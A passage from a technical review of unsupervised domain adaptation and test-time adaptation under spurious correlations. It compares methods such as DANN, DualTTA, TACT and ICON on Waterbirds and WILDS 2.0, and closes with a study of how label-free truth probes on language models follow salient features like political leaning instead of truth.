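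DANN gained 9 points on Spawrious but lost 13 on Kim and colleagues' Waterbirds. One likely reason is that their target contained only waterbirds, while the Spawrious task covers four dog breeds. Alignment can also discourage a model from using the background if the common backgrounds in the target differ from those in the source data. Napoli doesn't report how breeds and backgrounds are paired in the target, so it is unclear whether a decorrelation penalty, which assumes they are unrelated, would have done better.

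Results depend as much on the dataset as on the method. Napoli found that DANN lowered accuracy from 84.2% to 72.6% on humpback whale recordings from different monitoring programmes, while MMD raised it to 87.7%.

### Test-time adaptation on all four groups

*Dual Strategies for Test-Time Adaptation* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) evaluated several test-time methods on targets that contain every combination of class and misleading cue. These targets avoid the main weakness of a one-group target, on which a classifier can score perfectly by always giving the same answer. Such a classifier would have a worst-group accuracy of zero on the targets used here.

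DualTTA makes two changes to each test picture and measures how far the probability of the network's original answer falls. One change cuts the picture into patches and shuffles them, which destroys the shape of the bird but keeps much of the texture and colour. The other changes the average and spread of the features in an early layer, which alters the style but keeps the shape.

- If the probability falls by more than 0.4 after shuffling and by less than 0.7 after the style change, DualTTA treats the answer as probably right and trains the network to be more confident.
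- If it falls by less than 0.4 after shuffling and by more than 0.7 after the style change, DualTTA treats the answer as probably wrong and trains the network to be less confident.
- DualTTA does not train on the remaining pictures.

If a network still predicts "waterbird" after the image has been cut into patches and shuffled, breaking up the bird, it may have based the prediction on the water. DeYO, the method from *Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation*, already used shuffling to select images, but it trained only on predictions whose probability fell enough after shuffling.

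| Method | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | Coloured digits, average | Coloured digits, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 81.8% | 62.9% | 63.5% | 20.1% |
| Tent | 83.6% | 55.0% | 56.5% | 9.0% |
| SAR | 82.9% | 53.6% | 58.1% | 11.8% |
| EATA | 80.7% | 52.2% | 60.7% | 17.6% |
| DeYO | 87.2% | 72.0% | 78.0% | 65.6% |
| DualTTA | 88.4% | 72.5% | 82.1% | 68.8% |

Tent, SAR and EATA all increase the network's confidence, though SAR and EATA do so mainly on pictures where it is already fairly confident. All three lowered worst-group accuracy on both datasets. On Waterbirds, Tent raised average accuracy by about 2 points but lowered worst-group accuracy by 8, so a developer who looked only at the average would have missed the drop. These results are direct evidence that training on confident guesses can strengthen a background correlation.

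Most of DualTTA's improvement comes from its shuffling check, which tests what happens when the object loses its shape. On coloured digits, Nguyen and colleagues found that average accuracy fell from 82.1% to 74.6% without this check, and to 79.2% without the style check. On Waterbirds, DualTTA's worst-group accuracy is only about half a point above DeYO's. The method also assumes that shape identifies the class, so it could discard useful evidence for a species that is easier to recognise by its plumage than by its outline.

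### Removing directions that altered copies reveal

A method from 2025 comes closer to the projection used for decorrelation. Liu, Qiao and colleagues, in *Test-Time Adaptation by Causal Trimming*, start by making several copies of each test input, altered in ways that should not affect its class. They compute the features of the original and the copies, then find the directions in which these features vary most. If e₁, …, eₘ are those directions, each of length 1, the method replaces the features z with

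z − Σᵢ (z · eᵢ)eᵢ.

It removes the same directions from the classifier's weights and averages the result over the test inputs seen so far.

In the numerical example, the ideal altered copy of (x, b) would be (x, −b), the same bird on the other background. These differ only in b, so the method removes b and the classifier becomes the sign of x. This would work even if class and background were correlated in the target, because the bird is the same in both copies. The developer needs a way to change the background without changing the bird, but does not need background labels either.

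Liu and colleagues call the basic method TACT. A second version also trains the network on TACT's predictions.

| Data and measure | No adaptation | Best other method | TACT | TACT with further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird calls, macro F1 | 22.7 | 27.4 | 31.1 | 31.3 |
| Camelyon17 tumour slides, accuracy | 62.3% | 83.0% | 70.2% | 83.7% |
| CivilComments, worst-group accuracy | 55.4% | 56.6% | 71.8% | 72.0% |
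| ImageNet-R, artistic renditions of objects, accuracy | 41.8% | 48.8% | 43.6% | 48.8% |
| ImageNet-V2, newer photographs of objects, accuracy | 63.0% | 63.3% | 63.3% | 63.4% |

Macro F1 combines missed and false detections and gives every species equal weight. The large gain on CivilComments is the most relevant result for spurious correlations. The task is to detect toxic comments, and in the training data toxicity is linked to mentions of certain demographic groups. Liu and colleagues targeted this misleading feature precisely by making altered copies with added short sentences that mention such groups. For the two ImageNet datasets, they didn't know what had caused the shift and used general image changes. TACT alone gained less than 2 points on those datasets.

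The settings of every method were chosen using target labels. For TACT, these include the number of copies and the number of directions to remove, so a developer without labels might not achieve the same gains.

### Realistic data: WILDS 2.0

WILDS 2.0, the 2021 benchmark from Sagawa and colleagues, tests whether unlabelled data help with changes that occur in practice. It adds 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight datasets, making each 3 to 13 times larger. The researchers ran more than 600 experiments and chose settings using labelled data from domains separate from both the source and the target.

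The experiments compared two alignment methods with three forms of self-training. The simplest, Pseudo-Label, updates its pseudo-labels with every batch. FixMatch also does this, but trains the network to give the same answer on a heavily distorted copy of the picture. Noisy Student finishes training one network before using it to label data for the next. The last column of the table shows results for networks pretrained on unlabelled data without predicting classes, then trained as usual on the source data. For images, the pretraining method is SwAV, which trains the network to put altered copies of a picture in the same cluster. For text, the network is trained to predict missing words.

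| Dataset and target measure | Source only | CORAL | DANN | Pseudo-Label | FixMatch | Noisy Student | Pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam, animal species, macro F1 | 32.2 | 27.9 | 31.9 | 30.3 | 31.0 | 32.1 | 29.0 |
| Camelyon17, tumours, accuracy | 82.0% | 77.9% | 68.4% | 67.7% | 71.0% | 86.7% | 91.4% |
| FMoW, land use, worst-region accuracy | 34.8% | 34.1% | 34.6% | 33.7% | 32.1% | 37.8% | 36.3% |
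| PovertyMap, wealth, worst correlation | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.33 | – | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| GlobalWheat, wheat heads, accuracy | 50.5% | – | – | 42.7% | – | 49.3% | – |
| OGB-MolPCBA, molecules, average precision | 28.3 | 26.6 | 20.4 | 19.7 | – | 27.5 | – |
| CivilComments, toxicity, worst-group accuracy | 66.6% | – | – | 66.9% | – | – | 65.7% |
| Amazon, review stars, accuracy at 10th percentile of users | 54.2% | 53.3% | 53.3% | 52.3% | – | – | 53.9% |

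Only Noisy Student and pretraining produced clear gains, and only on Camelyon17 and FMoW. Faulty software is unlikely to explain the failures, because every tested method except CORAL beat source-only training on a standard test that shifts from photographs to sketches.

On Camelyon17, randomly changing the images during source training, including their colours, raised accuracy from 70.8% to 82.0%. Slides from different hospitals differ in their staining, so these changes probably made colour a less reliable cue. Pretraining on unlabelled target slides then added 9.4 points, a smaller gain than the simpler image changes gave.

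iWildCam looks most like the ecologist's problem, but none of its unlabelled pictures come from the target cameras. The failure to improve on 32.2 is therefore evidence about learning from a wide variety of sites, not about training on the pictures that need labels. When the researchers used true labels for many of those extra pictures, the score rose to 44.0, so the pictures did contain useful information that the label-free methods failed to extract.

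### Later results on the same data

ICON, which clusters target inputs before using source labels, improved on several of these results in 2023. The last column shows results from ordinary training with true class labels for the "unlabelled" data, where Sagawa and colleagues had those labels.

| Dataset | Source only | ICON | True labels added |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 32.2 | 34.5 | 44.0 |
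| Camelyon17 | 82.0% | 93.8% | – |
| FMoW | 34.8% | 39.9% | 58.7% |
| PovertyMap | 0.49 | 0.49 | – |
| GlobalWheat | 50.5% | 52.3% | – |
| OGB-MolPCBA | 28.3 | 28.3 | – |
| CivilComments | 66.6% | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Amazon | 54.2% | 54.7% | 56.4% |

Much of the large gain on Camelyon17 came from pretraining. Yue and colleagues started from a network already trained with SwAV on source and target slides. This pretraining had reached 91.4% in 2021, and ICON added 2.4 points. Yue and colleagues also tested several other recent methods on WILDS 2.0, and those that could run on the data did worse than source-only training. ICON did well on most of these datasets but reached only 54.2% on Kim and colleagues' version of Waterbirds.

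*Learning to Adapt Frozen CLIP for Few-Shot Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (2025) starts from CLIP, a newer network pretrained on images and their captions. On iWildCam, its method beat an earlier adaptation method by 2.1 points of macro F1 with a large version of CLIP and by 5.1 points with a smaller one. On FMoW, the gains in worst-region accuracy were 0.3 and 3.1 points, respectively. The newer method's advantage was thus smaller with the larger network on both datasets.

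Even with strong pretrained features, a poor choice of model can lose more accuracy than a good method adds. In one Camelyon17 run in *Pseudo-Labeling for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Kernel GLMs* (2026), choosing when to stop training by source validation loss gave 69.5% accuracy on the target hospital. Choosing by pseudo-labels gave 75.7%, and choosing by true target labels gave 86.1%. In another run, choosing by pseudo-labels gave the same stopping point as choosing by true labels.

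None of these WILDS results isolates the effect of the background. A gain on Camelyon17 may come from better handling of stain colours, and a gain on iWildCam from better recognition of rare animals. The results are better evidence of whether unlabelled data help in practice than of whether using such data removes a particular correlation.

### Language models and the most salient feature

Researchers face a similar problem when they want a language model to judge whether claims are true but have no reliable labels. The unlabelled claims are like the target inputs, truth is like the bird, and any other noticeable property of the claims is like the background. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested what label-free methods find in this situation in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. The team included researchers from Anthropic and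 its fellowship programme.

The experiments tested two main approaches, mostly on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. In *bootstrapped prompting*, the model labels some examples, then sees those labels in its prompt while it labels more, over several rounds. This is self-training without changing the model's weights. The other approach fits a linear probe to the model's internal features. Each claim appears in two versions, one followed by "Yes" and the other by "No". *Contrast-consistent search* (CCS) looks for a direction along which the two versions get confident, opposite scores. Another method uses the direction along which the difference between the two versions' features varies most (the first principal component). Neither method requires the direction to represent truth.

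The experiments also tested whether a probe trained on an easy labelled task, comparing the sizes of numbers, worked on harder claims. All methods were scored on held-out examples. The table shows the results when the data contained a second feature unrelated to the intended one.

| Data | Intended feature | Competing feature | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school maths problems | Correct solution | A character in the prompt agrees with the solution | Most methods lost over 10 points |
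| GSM8K | Correct solution | Extra punctuation | Most changed by less than 5 points |
| GSM8K | Correct solution | Past or future tense | Most changed by less than 2 points |
| LIAR, political statements | Factual correctness | Political leaning | All except ensembles of principal components matched leaning better |
| Civil Comments, online comments | Sexual explicitness | Toxicity | All except bootstrapped prompting matched toxicity about as well or better |

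The prompts for LIAR and Civil Comments stated which feature the researchers wanted, but the model did not reliably follow it. The methods did well when the prompts asked for political leaning or toxicity instead, so the model could follow the more salient feature. In the GSM8K tests, the misleading feature appeared at random on the correct or the incorrect solution. Truth and the misleading feature were therefore unrelated in the unlabelled data, but this was not enough for the model to follow truth reliably. Decorrelation needs the same independence, but it also uses background labels to specify which feature to remove.

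A label-free probe finds a direction but doesn't identify which end of it means "true". Canavan and colleagues used labels to choose the end that gave the higher score, which favoured the probes.

They also varied the mix of classes in the unlabelled data, which matters when the target data contain mostly one class. On GSM8K, CCS did much worse when all the training solutions were correct than when half were, but did as well or better when all were incorrect. When the task was to detect malicious sequences of computer commands and at least 99% of the unlabelled sequences were safe, no method that learned from those sequences exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. The probe trained on number comparisons reached 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model, but only 0.67 with the smaller one.

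A further test mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. The shorter account of this work, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), reports that some methods learned to separate maths from politics instead of true from false. Bootstrapped prompting ended up marking every politically liberal answer as correct.

Combining many probes, or adding the easy labelled task to CCS, sometimes helped, but not reliably. The study used Llama 3.1, a model from 2024, and did not test fine-tuning, so stronger models or other training methods might do better. It also did not test disagreement methods such as ACE, which might recover truth and political leaning as separate classifiers.
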